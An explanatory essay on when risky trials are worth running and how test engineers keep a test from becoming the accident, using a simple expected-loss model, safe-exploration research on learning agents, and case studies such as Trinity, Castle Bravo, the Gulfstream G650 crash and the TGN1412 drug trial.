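Test planners usually have to decide without a reliable accident rate. A simple model can still help, because some of its results barely depend on the exact numbers. Suppose a group of hospitals wants to replace its patient records software. It can switch every hospital over on the same night or try the new software first.

### A small model

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
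|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the plan has a serious flaw | 0.05 |
| L | Loss at each site if the flaw shows in use | $100 million |
| n | Number of sites that would adopt the plan at once | 1 or 20 |
| s | Chance that a trial reveals the flaw, if there is one | 0.8 |
| k | Share of L suffered when the trial reveals the flaw | 0.1 or 1 |
| c | Cost of the trial, plus the expected harm from the test set-up itself | To be compared with a limit |

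The harm counted in c can happen even if the plan is sound. The danger from the oxygen in the Apollo 1 cabin counts toward c, because the crew faced it no matter how well the spacecraft and rocket worked together.

If the group goes straight ahead, there is a chance p that the software is flawed, and then all n hospitals lose L. The expected loss (the average over many imagined repetitions of the decision) is

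p × n × L

If the group tries the software first, it pays c whatever happens. When the software is flawed, the trial reveals this with chance s. The group then loses k × L and abandons the plan. With chance 1 − s the trial misses the flaw, and all n hospitals adopt the software and lose L each. The expected loss is

c + p × s × k × L + p × (1 − s) × n × L

This is smaller than the loss from going straight ahead when

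c < p × s × (n − k) × L

Here p × s is the chance that a flaw exists and the trial catches it, and (n − k) × L is the loss the group avoids if that happens. The right-hand side is therefore the largest loss worth accepting from the trial.

| Sites (n) | Share of the loss suffered in the trial (k) | Limit on c |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | $3.6 million |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 20 | 1 | $76 million |

With one hospital and k = 1, even a free trial has no benefit. Switching the hospital's only records system to the new software to see whether the switch works is the same as making the switch. If there is a flaw, the hospital discovers it by suffering the whole loss, and there is no second hospital that could benefit from the discovery.

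With 20 hospitals, the same full-scale trial is well worth its cost, because a loss at one hospital can prevent losses at the other 19. If the trial costs $5 million, it is worth running for as few as three hospitals.

The number of sites also affects which improvements to a trial are worth paying for. With 20 hospitals, reducing k from 1 to 0.1 raises the limit by only $3.6 million, while raising s from 0.8 to 0.9 at k = 1 raises it by $9.5 million, so the group should mainly want a trial that finds the flaw. With one hospital, it first has to bring k below 1. Test engineers have several ways to reduce both k and c.

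A trial can also do more damage than a failure in use, for instance if the testers have switched off a safeguard. If k were 1.5 for a single hospital, the limit would be minus $2 million, so the trial would be a mistake even if someone paid the hospital $1 million to run it.

### Doing neither

The group also has a third choice, keeping its old software. To compare it with the other two, the model must include the plan's benefit. Assume that each hospital gains B if the new software is sound and nothing if it is flawed.

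Adopting the software without a trial is better than doing nothing if (1 − p) × B is greater than p × L. In the example, B must exceed about $5.3 million. With 20 hospitals, a full-scale trial that costs $5 million reduces the expected loss from $100 million to $29 million, so B only has to exceed about $1.5 million. If the software is worth $3 million to each hospital, the group should adopt it only after a trial. The group should neither test nor adopt software that is worth only $1 million to each hospital.

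For one hospital with k = 1, a trial cannot justify a plan in this way. The hospital has to decide from the evidence it already has whether the plan is worth its risk, or find more evidence without carrying out the plan.

The drawback of doing nothing is that it teaches nothing. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, studied this problem for a learning program that can act or abstain. Abstaining always yields zero, while acting can yield a limited gain or an unlimited loss. Similar situations have similar results, and acting is known to yield a gain in one familiar situation, so the program can explore outwards from there. If every situation it meets is very unfamiliar, no strategy can guarantee good results, because the program can't tell without acting whether acting would always yield a gain or be ruinous. Liaw and Plaut conclude that it should then always abstain, although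 it may be giving up a gain each time.

### Where the model fails

The model assumes that all the sites adopt the plan at once. If the hospitals adopt it one a month, the first is in effect a trial for the rest. So n should include only the sites that would adopt the plan before a failure at one could stop the others. A flaw that takes a year to show may reach all 20 hospitals even in a gradual rollout.

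It also assumes that a flaw causes the full loss at every site. Many faults matter only in rare conditions. The faulty overspeed protection at Duvha, for example, would have mattered in service only if the turbine had suddenly lost its load. For such faults, L should be the expected loss over the system's remaining life, which may be much smaller than the damage from one failure. A test that deliberately creates the rare condition can then have a k well above 1.

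A trial may also lead people to reject a sound plan. If the chance of rejecting a sound plan is f, this adds f × (1 − p) × n × B to the expected cost. At f = 0.1 and a benefit of $4 million for each of 20 hospitals, that is $7.6 million, more than the trial itself costs in the example.

The expected harm in c is probably the hardest quantity to estimate. Planners have often treated it as zero, as NASA nearly did when it classed the plugs-out test as non-hazardous. They can at least use the model to work out how unlikely an accident must be. Suppose the limit is $3.6 million, the trial costs $1 million to run, and an accident caused by the set-up would cost $100 million. Then the trial is worthwhile only if the chance of such an accident is below 2.6%, and planners have a good case for it only if they can defend an estimate that low.

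Expected losses are a poor guide when a single loss would be impossible to recover from. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) explains that an average over many separate runs can differ from the average over time within a single run. If a trial has a 1% chance of bankrupting the company that runs it, about 99 of 100 companies that each run it once will survive, but a company that runs it 100 times in succession has only a 37% chance of surviving. A company planning a series of such trials should therefore judge the risk of the whole series, even though each trial may look worthwhile by itself.

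### Trinity: a question that no trial could answer

In July 1945 the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, exploded its first bomb in the New Mexico desert. The test, called Trinity, was a sensible way to find out whether the bomb worked. But three years earlier the physicist Edward Teller had suggested that an atomic explosion might heat the air so much that nitrogen nuclei fused, releasing enough energy to make more of them fuse, until the whole atmosphere had burned.

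Scientists could not safely answer that question by exploding a bomb. In the model, k was 1, and n was also 1 however many bombs the United States planned to build, because the first failure would have destroyed everything. The limit on c was therefore zero, so they had to rule out the danger by calculation.

*Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) reports that Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at the Los Alamos laboratory, estimated that the chance of a nuclear explosion igniting the atmosphere was very low. He could not entirely exclude it because nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

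Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in a secret report the year after the test. The reaction could spread only if fusion produced energy faster than the hot air lost it as radiation. They had no measured fusion rate, so they estimated one from the size of a nitrogen nucleus. In one version of the calculation they also ignored the electrical repulsion that keeps slower nuclei apart, which exaggerated the danger. Even so, the radiation losses always exceeded the energy from fusion, although the margin shrank at higher temperatures.

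A laboratory experiment could have strengthened this argument. An accelerator can fire nitrogen nuclei at one another in quantities far too small to ignite anything, so k is practically zero. Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, later recalled agreeing with Robert Oppenheimer in 1942 that more experiments were necessary. But physicists didn't measure the reaction until the early 1950s, at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, using an accelerator built for the purpose. They found that nitrogen fuses less readily than Teller and his colleagues had assumed. The calculation had therefore erred on the side of safety, but the test went ahead years before anyone had the data to confirm this.

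Compton also remembered setting a limit on the acceptable risk. He discussed it with the novelist Pearl Buck in 1959, but accounts of the interview differ. According to Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Compton approved the test after calculating odds of slightly less than one in three million. The passage quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* gives the limit as three in one million, nine times higher. Because the accident would have killed everyone alive, about 2.3 billion people in 1945, even these small probabilities mean roughly 770 or 6,900 expected deaths, not counting people who would never have been born.

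Horgan's *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* reports that Bethe later insisted there was "no chance whatever" of igniting the atmosphere. He was right about the physics. Physical laws determine whether air can burn in this way, so a figure such as one in three million can only describe the chance that the physicists were wrong. It is hard to be that confident in a new calculation. If it had a one in 10,000 chance of containing a serious error, and a serious error meant a 1% chance of ignition, the risk from errors alone would be one in a million.

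Cancelling Trinity would not have removed this risk unless the United States also gave up the bomb, since an untested bomb dropped on a city would also have heated the air. Compton told Buck that it was better "to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. But Germany had surrendered two months before Trinity. The United States was still at war with Japan, but the benefit that might have justified the risk had changed, so the 1942 decision was worth reconsidering.

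The success of a 20-kiloton bomb also did not settle the question for larger ones. The 1946 report exempted bombs that "greatly exceed" those then under consideration, and within a decade the United States was testing hydrogen bombs hundreds of times as powerful. Some scientists worried about a chain reaction in water before the Navy's 1946 tests, and Bethe (1946) called such concern "very well taken" and then examined it in detail.

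### The limits of learning by trying

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that an agent cannot safely learn everything by trial and error. The theorem concerns a program that starts without knowing how its environment works, then repeatedly chooses an action and receives a reward between 0 and 1.

The program is "strongly asymptotically optimal" if, in every environment that a computer could simulate, it eventually does about as well as possible from wherever it has ended up. Formally, let V be the future reward it can expect after its history so far, with later rewards counting for less and the total scaled to a maximum of 1. Let V* be what the best possible strategy could expect from the same point. Then V* − V must tend to zero with probability 1. Past mistakes don't count against the program, so one that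 is stuck at the bottom of a pit can still meet this standard by doing as well as possible there.

The theorem also assumes that the real environment contains no "heaven", meaning no course of action that leads to almost the maximum reward for ever. Under its assumptions, any event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible, meaning that the program no longer gets recurring, recognisable opportunities to cause it. If the event is the program's own destruction, the program will end up either destroyed or "incapacitated". Cohen and colleagues use that word because an agent in the real world that could no longer destroy itself would have lost a great deal of ability, as would a person without access to anything sharp, high or hot.

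The proof depends on the program never being able to stop experimenting. If it gives up an action after a thousand tries, there is still some possible environment, consistent with everything it has seen, in which the next try would have brought maximum reward forever. A program that guarantees good results in every environment has to allow for that one, so it must keep trying everything. If each dangerous attempt has at least a chance ε of destroying the program, its chance of surviving m attempts is at most (1 − ε)^m, which tends to zero as m grows. With ε at one in 1,000, its chance of surviving 1,000 attempts is at most 37%, and its chance of surviving 10,000 is less than one in 20,000.

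They also proved a slightly weaker result for programs that need to do well only on average over time. But neither theorem shows when the disaster will happen, or that a laboratory is wrong to run a dozen tests and stop. The results apply to agents that must eventually find the best option in any possible world. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and he was right not to test it.

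An agent that weighs probabilities can give up in the same way. In one of Cohen and colleagues' examples, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5, while a second action gives nothing until some unknown date and 1 from then on, though it may never give any reward. Trying the second action at the start is worthwhile because it raises the expected value from 0.5 to at least 0.5875. If it fails at step 100, the value of trying it again is below 0.46, so the agent should stick with the safe action, even though it may then miss the higher reward forever.

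Another solution is to learn from someone who already knows the dangers. Cohen and colleagues designed a program that leaves exploration to a mentor, and tested it in a simulated grid where about a fifth of the squares held permanent traps. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. The program consulted it on about 7% of steps and collected more reward than the mentor did. Programs that explored for themselves kept exploring until they fell into traps.

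Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) showed in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that, in the worst case, a program must either keep asking a mentor for help at a steady rate or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. It can do better if the mentor's way of deciding is simple enough to learn. At Trinity there was no mentor to ask, because nobody had ever exploded an atomic bomb.

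### Castle Bravo: a trial whose harm fell on others

In the Castle Bravo test of 1 March 1954, the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Its planners expected a yield of 6 megatons, but it reached 15, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014). The fuel was lithium deuteride, in which 40% of the lithium was the isotope lithium-6. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* explains that scientists had not realised how much energy this fuel would add.

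Fallout from the Castle Bravo nuclear test reached inhabited atolls within hours. According to *Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), about 665 islanders received excessive radiation. American forces had to evacuate three atolls. The fallout also hit a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, and one of its crew later died.

Kunkle and Ristvet argue that the fallout would have contaminated the islands even if the bomb's yield had been as predicted. A later test of 7 megatons produced a cloud almost as high. The bomb's designers had also given 15 megatons as the maximum possible yield 11 days before the test, and the task force was supposed to base its protection of people on the maximum. Kunkle worked for Los Alamos, which designed the bomb, and Ristvet for a Defense Department agency, so they may have wanted to defend the designers. But their argument makes the planning look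 worse, since it means a correct prediction of the yield would not have protected the islanders.

The main mistake was in the fallout forecast. According to *The Bravo Accident*, planners knew that some winds might blow towards the nearest inhabited atolls, but they thought debris would take 12 to 15 hours to arrive and would have decayed to safe levels by then. They were thinking of slow winds at low altitude and did not allow enough for the harmful fallout, which came from the top of the cloud, in the stratosphere.

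Months earlier, scientists had scaled up the fallout pattern from a 1.1-kiloton explosion in Nevada to predict fallout from the Castle bombs. The resulting map showed the inhabited atolls well clear of danger. But Bravo was nearly 14,000 times as powerful as the Nevada explosion, and it exploded on wet coral instead of dry desert. The planners had little confidence in the scaling, but they had no better evidence that the islands would be safe.

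In the model, the fallout belongs in c, not in the loss from a flawed plan. The bomb worked, and although its high yield made the fallout worse, a bomb that performed exactly as predicted would also have contaminated the islands. The planners meant to study the bomb, but they also ran an unintended experiment on fallout.

### People who never agreed to the risk

The model adds up losses regardless of who bears them, so a tester that counts only its own losses will run too many dangerous trials. Suppose the limit on c is $3.6 million, and a trial costs a company $1 million but exposes its neighbours to an expected harm of $5 million. The trial looks worthwhile to the company, although it does more harm than good overall. Conversely, if a failure in use would mainly hurt customers, a company may refuse to pay for a trial that would protect them.

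Making the company pay for all the harm would correct both mistakes, but many people would still object to imposing a risk on people without their consent. Astronauts and test pilots can accept a risk, but the people of Rongelap, one of the evacuated atolls, never had that choice. Paying them afterwards would not mean that they had agreed, and it might compensate them for a lost harvest but not for a death.

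Consent also requires information. Gus Grissom's crew chose to board Apollo 1 and wanted the hatch closed for the rehearsal, but nobody had told them that the test was hazardous. They had accepted the general risks of their profession, but they could not judge the risk of this test.

But requiring everyone's consent to every risk would be impractical. Anyone living under a flight path could veto a test flight, and nobody could drive past a pedestrian without permission. People accept such risks partly because the risks are small and shared. Drivers are pedestrians too, and in a democracy both have some say over the speed limit.

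Hardly any of this applied in the Marshall Islands. The islanders did not test bombs near anyone else, and they had no vote in the United States, which governed them and chose the site. It was for the islanders to judge whether nuclear deterrence protected them too, even if American officials might have argued that it did. The harm was also substantial. The National Security Archive cites an estimate by the US National Cancer Institute that fallout from American tests might account for up to 1.6% of all cancers among Marshallese people alive between 1948 and 1970. For the 82 people exposed on Rongelap and nearby Ailinginae, the estimate is 55%. The Rongelap community returned home in 1957 and left again in 1985, after reports that the atoll was still contaminated.

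So it seems better to treat consent as a separate condition than as a large number in c. Before exposing third parties to a serious risk without their agreement, the testers should be able to give them a reason they could accept. The best reason is that the third parties would be in more danger without the trial.

The Trinity nuclear test is a difficult case for any rule about risks to third parties. The risk of igniting the atmosphere fell on everyone on Earth, and wartime secrecy meant that nobody could ask them to accept it. If the chance was zero, they needed no protection from it, but only a few physicists could judge that, and they worked for the project running the test.

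### What happens if nobody runs the trial?

Refusing a dangerous trial may only move the risk to when the system is in use. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that even if developers train an AI system entirely in a laboratory, where every error is recoverable, a sufficiently general system will still meet new situations in use and may then behave unpredictably. It proposes that the system recognise unfamiliar situations and ask for help.

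The argument for a trial is strong when the plan will go ahead anyway. In the example with 20 hospitals, skipping a full-scale trial that costs $5 million raises the expected loss from $29 million to $100 million. Patients at the hospital that goes first bear a risk for the others, but they would have borne it anyway if all 20 had switched on the same night. The group can therefore justify the trial in a way that those patients could reasonably accept.

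The same reason could not have justified the Bravo test to the islanders of Rongelap. The United States did not intend to use hydrogen bombs in war near their homes, so nearly all the danger to them came from testing. Cancelling Bravo might have left the United States with a less reliable weapon, but it would not have exposed Rongelap to the same fallout risk later.

The argument that refusing a trial moves the risk into actual use is also weaker if refusal would end the plan, because the system would then never be used. Supporters of a trial have a motive to say that the plan will go ahead regardless, so whoever approves the trial should check whether that is true.

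A trial can usually be postponed instead of cancelled. Cancelling the Chernobyl turbine test for good would have left a gap in the plant's protection. But when the reactor's power collapsed on the night of the test, the staff could have waited until the next planned shutdown. The plant would have run for a few more months with a risk it had already carried since 1983.

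## How do test engineers keep a test from becoming the accident?

Planners can usually test a system in several ways, some far less dangerous than others. Choosing a safer method can reduce the risk more than any later precaution.

### Looking for a less dangerous test

The FAA encourages its flight testers to look for a substitute test, a less dangerous test that yields the same information or most of it. Under its 2021 order on certification tests, *Aircraft Certification Service Flight Test Risk Management*, planners consider whether they need a test in its present form or could get the answer from a laboratory, a simulator or a calculation.

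Engineers can make a pressure test safer by filling the tank with water instead of gas. Either will show whether the tank can hold 10 megapascals (MPa), about 100 times atmospheric pressure, because both push equally hard on the walls at that pressure. But if the tank bursts, gas expands violently to many times its volume, while water expands by less than half a percent.

ASME's *Stored Energy Calculations for Pneumatic Pressure Test* (2008), part of an American engineering standard, contains a formula for the energy that the gas would release:

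E = P × V / (γ − 1) × [1 − (Pₐ / P)^((γ − 1) / γ)]

Here P is the absolute test pressure, V the volume and Pₐ atmospheric pressure, 0.101 MPa. The constant γ depends on the gas and is 1.4 for air or nitrogen. The part before the bracket is the heat energy in the compressed gas, here 25 megajoules (MJ). The bracket is the share the gas gives up as it expands to atmospheric pressure, here 0.73. Multiplying the two gives about 18 MJ.

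For water, the energy is approximately

E = P² × V / (2K)

where K, about 2,200 MPa, measures how strongly water resists compression. A pressure of 10 MPa shrinks the water by only P/K, or 0.45%, so the pump does very little work on it. The result is about 0.02 MJ.

| Contents of the tank | Stored energy | Equivalent in TNT |
|---|---|---|
| Air or nitrogen at 10 MPa | 18 MJ | 4.3 kg |
| Water at 10 MPa | 0.02 MJ | 5 g |
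| Air or nitrogen at 0.2 MPa | 0.09 MJ | 21 g |

Water stores about 1/800 as much energy as gas at the same pressure, and testing with water reveals a weak wall just as well. Technical Safety BC, the regulator in British Columbia, Canada, therefore makes water the standard method for pressure tests.

Engineers sometimes test with gas because water is unsuitable. Companies that handle industrial gases or liquefied natural gas need to keep their equipment dry, according to *New Criteria for Safety Distances during Pneumatic Pressure Testing* (2018). Water can also freeze, or damage the pipes or the process. Even then, engineers may not need gas, because the American piping code quoted in *Pressure Testing* (2008) allows another suitable non-toxic liquid. Apollo engineers similarly tested propellant tanks with liquid Freon.

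A water test can miss leaks that only gas can get through. Engineers can prove the tank's strength with water and then look for leaks with gas at a much lower pressure. The gas test still needs care, because gas at 0.2 MPa, about one atmosphere above its surroundings, stores four times as much energy as the water did at 10 MPa. Jefferson Lab's *ES&H Manual*, the safety rules of an American physics laboratory, also requires engineers to count the chemical energy of any fluid that can burn or explode.

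*Crash During Experimental Test Flight* (2012), an American accident investigation by the NTSB, describes how Gulfstream simulated engine failure while developing the G650 business jet. In February 2011, its pilots practised takeoffs with a failed engine by reducing the power of both engines equally instead of cutting the power of one. This gave the same total thrust without pulling the aircraft to one side. It could not show how the jet handled with uneven thrust, so the company also flew tests with one engine idling.

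### Finding the hazards of the set-up

On 2 April 2011, one of those tests killed two pilots and two engineers at Roswell, New Mexico. During the takeoff run, the co-pilot pulled the right engine back to idle, and the pilot then raised the nose to take off on the left one. The right wing stalled as the aircraft left the ground. The wingtip hit the runway, and the aircraft slid across the airport and caught fire.

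Gulfstream had not finished the software that would keep customers' G650s from stalling, so the test pilots relied on a display and on a device that shakes the control column to warn of a stall. Gulfstream's engineers knew that a wing stalls at a smaller angle to the oncoming air near the ground than it does higher up, but they underestimated the difference. They had set the warning for 12.3°, and the wing stalled at 11.2°.

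Planners can look for such dangers by treating the test set-up as a system of its own. The FAA has them list what could go wrong in each test, what could cause it and what would follow, concentrating on hazards that the test adds to ordinary flying. They judge how likely and how serious each hazard is, and rate the risk as low, medium, high or unacceptable. They do this before allowing for any precautions, because a planner who was too confident in a precaution could otherwise lower the rating, and the test would receive less scrutiny.

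Gulfstream went through a similar process but correctly rated its single-engine takeoffs as high risk, whereas NASA had failed to class the Apollo 1 rehearsal as hazardous. Gulfstream's hazard sheet covered an aircraft leaving the runway or striking the ground. It did not mention a stall at low altitude or a sudden roll, although the company had seen similar events while testing two earlier models. The high-risk rating therefore did not help the crew prepare for a stall or roll.

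People from outside the project may notice what its own staff have missed, and they have less to lose if the schedule slips. Under the FAA's order, the project's own pilot or engineer can approve the plan for a low-risk test. A medium-risk plan needs approval from a safety officer, or from a pilot or engineer who did not help to develop it. A high-risk plan needs approval from a manager who will not be flying the test.

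Gulfstream had good reason to want such a reviewer because of its schedule. The company had promised to have the G650 certified by the third quarter of 2011. Two days before the crash, the FAA wrote to Gulfstream that its pace had "proven to be unrealistic". One director later told investigators that managers had avoided extending the schedule because people would then slow down. Deborah Hersman, who chaired the NTSB, said that deadlines are "essential motivators" but that safety must come before schedule (AIN, 2012).

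The FAA had no formal authority over tests a manufacturer runs while developing an aircraft, so it could not have stopped these. Any independent review at that stage had to come from Gulfstream itself. The NTSB thought experts from elsewhere in the company might have noticed that the crew was trying to reach impossible speeds.

### Deciding in advance when to stop

Gulfstream should have checked those speeds at a hold point, where a test must stop until a named person agrees that it may continue. The company had promised customers that the G650 could take off within 6,000 feet, which required a low speed just after liftoff. Its engineers chose the lowest speed the regulations allowed and assumed the aircraft could achieve it. In November 2010 they measured the slowest speeds at which the G650 could leave the ground, and they could have learned from those results that the assumption was wrong.

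The engineer who led the takeoff tests also had to analyse the results and write them up. He finished a draft about a week before the crash, but the group that had calculated the takeoff speeds did not review it until a month afterwards. A hold point would have required a manager to confirm that the group had used the measurements before anyone flew the next tests. After the accident, Gulfstream raised the target speed for the conditions of the last flight from 135 to 150 knots.

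An abort criterion is a condition, set before a test, that ends the test if it is met. The day before the crash, the lead engineer told the team to abandon a takeoff if the nose rose to 11° early on. This limit was sensible because the wing stalled at about 11° to the air, and at liftoff that angle is nearly the same as the angle of the nose.

But nobody wrote the limit on the test cards or specified how long it applied. The nose eventually had to rise above 11° for the aircraft to climb at the target speed, and Gulfstream's pilots and engineers had different ideas about when this became acceptable. Five members of the team were following the tests from a trailer, but none of them had the job of watching for the limit.

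On the tenth of the day's twelve takeoffs, the nose reached 11° half a second after liftoff. An engineer in the trailer reported that it was a little high. The pilot explained that he was trying to reach the target speed, and the tests continued. If the team had set a clear limit for the first moments of flight and made someone responsible for calling it, they would probably have stopped to look at the data two takeoffs before the crash. The FAA now advises planners to define such criteria and choose who will decide when they have been met.

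A plan also needs a rule for departures from it. The FAA's order lets a crew change a test only if the change stays within the approved safety plan and adds no risk, and only if all its members agree. Stopping the test for every departure would be simpler, but crews would soon resent stopping for harmless ones. Under the order, a crew that discovers it has underestimated a risk stops until someone has reassessed it, and any member can stop a test that seems too dangerous.

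Reactor rules follow a similar principle. In the United States, 10 CFR 50.59 has long required operators to check an unusual test against the plant's safety analysis, and to get the regulator's approval first if the test could more than minimally increase the likelihood of an accident. After Chernobyl, where the staff had changed the test on the spot, the IAEA's advisory group called for a similar rule.

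The crew at Roswell had no such rule. The pilot changed how he raised the nose from one takeoff to the next, during a test that their own company had classed as high risk. The lead engineer remarked that he had hoped to spend the day finding a technique they liked.

### Increasing exposure in steps

Test engineers usually begin with the safest conditions and move towards the most dangerous ones. Pilots might start with both engines running, for example, or doctors with a small dose. If something is wrong, a small problem may appear before a large one. This works only if the danger gives an early sign and the testers wait long enough to see and understand it.

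In a London drug trial on 13 March 2006, the testers did not wait long enough between volunteers. The drug, TGN1412, was an antibody that stimulated T cells, a type of immune cell. Animal studies had detected no toxic effects, and the drug had never been given to a human. *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006) reports that eight healthy men received infusions 10 minutes apart, starting at 8 a.m. Six received the drug and two received salt water.

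Severe headaches began 50 to 90 minutes after the infusions. Even if the first man received the drug and reacted after only 50 minutes, staff had already started at least five infusions before they could see that something was wrong. All six men who received the drug became critically ill, with lung and kidney damage. They all survived, but two needed intensive organ support, one for 8 days and the other for 16.

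All six men given the drug had lower back pain within 95 minutes. If the staff had given it to one man and waited two hours, they would almost certainly have harmed one person instead of six. Treating all eight men at two-hour intervals would have taken 14 hours instead of 70 minutes, a short delay in a drug programme that lasts for years. In *Inquiry into adverse events in trial blames drug, not study design*, the medicines expert Joe Collier made the same criticism of the trial and accused Britain's drug regulator of "covering its back" when it defended the design.

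The European Medicines Agency (EMA) responded in 2007 with guidance on first trials in humans. The current version, *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017), recommends giving the drug to one person first and watching for reactions before treating the rest of the group. If the trial includes a placebo, one more person can receive that at the same time, so that staff still don't know who has the drug. The guideline also covers when to stop a trial and when to move to the next dose, as described in the EMA's *Revised guideline on first-in-human clinical trials* (2017). In Britain, an expert group recommended independent scientific advice before anyone approves the first human trial of a high-risk drug, according to Applied Clinical Trials.

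Treating one person first protects the others only from reactions that appear during the wait. A day's delay does not protect them from harm that takes a week to develop or appears only after repeated doses. In 2016 another first-in-human trial, in Rennes, France, killed one person and put five more in hospital. Research Professional News (2017) reported that investigators found shortcomings in how the trial was run but concluded that it had complied with existing rules. The EMA then revised its guidance.

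Gulfstream's engineers misread early signs that appeared months before the crash. Twice during takeoff tests, the G650 suddenly rolled 8° to the right just after leaving the ground. Each time, the other pilot pushed the nose down and the crew recovered. Later analysis showed that the right wing had stalled both times.

| Date | Predicted stall angle near the ground | Angle at which the wing stalled | What the team concluded at the time |
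|---|---|---|---|
| 16 November 2010 | 12.2° | 11.6° | The pilot had raised the nose too far |
| 14 March 2011 | About 13° | 11.0° | The aircraft had slipped sideways while a stabilising system was off |
| 2 April 2011 | 13.1° | 11.2° | None, because the aircraft crashed |

After the first roll, the crew immediately repeated the test and it went well. The explanation that the pilot had raised the nose too far was partly right, but it did not explain why the aircraft rolled at an angle that should have been safe. The team reasonably decided that pilots should work up to the most dangerous version of the test more gradually, but did not correct the wrong prediction about the safe angle.

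After the second roll, the pilots first thought they had stalled, and the lead engineer worried about this too. But the data showed that the angle of attack had stayed about 1.5° below the predicted stall angle, so he and a senior test pilot rejected the correct explanation, even though the roll was the best evidence that the prediction was wrong.

In March 2011, Gulfstream also raised the threshold for its stall warning from 85% to 90% of a standard measure of the wing's usable angle. During the second roll the wing reached about 86%, so the warning did not activate, which made a stall seem less likely.

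On the day of the crash, the team was still advancing in steps, but towards the wrong goal. In each of the first eleven takeoffs, the aircraft was 4 to 12 knots too fast when it reached 35 feet. To slow it down, the pilot spent less and less time with the nose at 9° before raising it further. The engineers measured how close each attempt came to the target speed. They did not realise that the same changes were bringing the wing closer to a stall, because they thought it had another two degrees to spare.

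The railway team at Eckwersheim made a similar mistake when it recorded nothing to report after a train greatly overshot a braking point. In both cases the run had ended without damage, so it was easy to treat as a success. A better rule is to stop after any result the plan did not predict and check the explanation before continuing. Gulfstream adopted a version of this rule after the accident. If the aircraft behaved differently from a computer simulation at the test site, engineers would stop, review the data, and resume only when they could explain the difference.

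### Keeping people away and preparing rescue

If a test goes wrong despite these precautions, keeping people away limits how many it can hurt. The FAA advises carrying only the crew needed to run the test safely, which would have excluded the guests on the train at Eckwersheim. For pressure tests with gas, Technical Safety BC sets a minimum distance for everyone, based on how far the blast wave might reach. But in 2018, according to *New Criteria for Safety Distances during Pneumatic Pressure Testing*, the industry still had no commonly recognised guidance on how far away people should stand.

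Test engineers can easily underestimate how far people need to be from a test. Gulfstream's trailer at Roswell stood about 1,000 feet to the right of the runway's centreline. The G650 veered right and missed the trailer, but hit a concrete structure that was also about 1,000 feet from the centreline. It stopped nearly 2,000 feet from the centreline, about 300 feet from the airport's control tower.

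The four people aboard could have survived the impact, and three had left their seats, but all four died from smoke and burns. The airport's firefighters had offered to stand by during tests, but Gulfstream had not asked them to or told them which tests were high risk. The first fire engine arrived about four minutes after the aircraft stopped. The NTSB thought a faster response might not have saved anyone, because the fire spread so quickly. A colleague who reached the aircraft within seconds could not get near the doors. Gulfstream now has fire crews wait outside their station during high-risk tests.

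The London drug trial took place in rented space at a hospital, so the volunteers were close to an intensive care unit, which probably helped to save them. Even so, the trial's staff moved the first man there only after 12 hours and the other five after 16. They had sent blood samples to an outside laboratory eight hours after the infusions, as planned, so they did not have the results while the men were getting worse. A rescue plan should therefore cover how staff will recognise an emergency and when they will call for help, as well as who will come.

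### Checking the system afterwards

A test can leave a system in worse condition than before. Someone may forget to reopen a valve or reconnect an alarm, or the test may have strained a part beyond its limits. The FAA's checklist for the post-flight discussion covers whether the crew exceeded any limits and whether the aircraft needs an inspection as a result.

A step forgotten after a test can matter later, as it did in the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. When the main pumps supplying water to the plant's steam generators stopped, the emergency pumps started as designed, but closed valves blocked their water. Workers had closed them two days earlier to test the emergency system and had apparently not reopened them. Operators discovered the closed valves after eight minutes. A presidential commission concluded that this delay did not significantly affect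 the outcome but added to the operators' confusion while they were missing a more serious fault.

Before the test, while planners are deciding what to change, they do best to list everything that must be restored afterward. Someone other than the person who made the changes should then check each item after the test, because people who believe they have reopened a valve are likely to see it as open even when it is closed.

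### Does this just produce paperwork?

Test engineers can reasonably complain that such rules produce forms instead of safety. Gulfstream's crash happened even though the company had held a safety review in October 2010, prepared hazard sheets for its riskier tests, and had crews go through the sheets before flying. The FAA had also found the company's method of assessing risk adequate for certification tests.

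More forms might even have made things worse, because the lead engineer was already planning the tests, preparing the cards, giving the briefings, running the flights and writing the reports. He needed fewer duties, or a colleague to share them. Gulfstream's test manual assigned the analysis to a different engineer, but the company had not updated the manual in more than 12 years, and many of the staff did not know what was in it. Gulfstream had also abolished the post of chief safety officer in 2002 because, a senior manager said, there was not enough work.

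But the crash is stronger evidence against safety paperwork that nobody uses than against procedures in general. Gulfstream's review board could have met again after either of the sudden rolls but didn't, and the company didn't update its safety documents as its knowledge of the aircraft changed. A written rule is most useful when it tells a specific person what to do at a specific moment. Gulfstream could have printed an 11° limit on a card in one line and assigned someone to watch for it.

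The evidence that these practices reduce accidents is mostly indirect. In the Flight Test Safety Committee's *Update on FAA Order 4040.26 Aircraft Certification Service Flight Test Risk Management*, a speaker said that the FAA first issued the order because of a 1996 crash, the last fatal accident involving one of its flight testers. The talk covers the 2021 version, so the agency had gone at least 25 years without another. If such accidents had previously happened once a decade on average, a gap that long would have only about an 8% chance of happening by luck.

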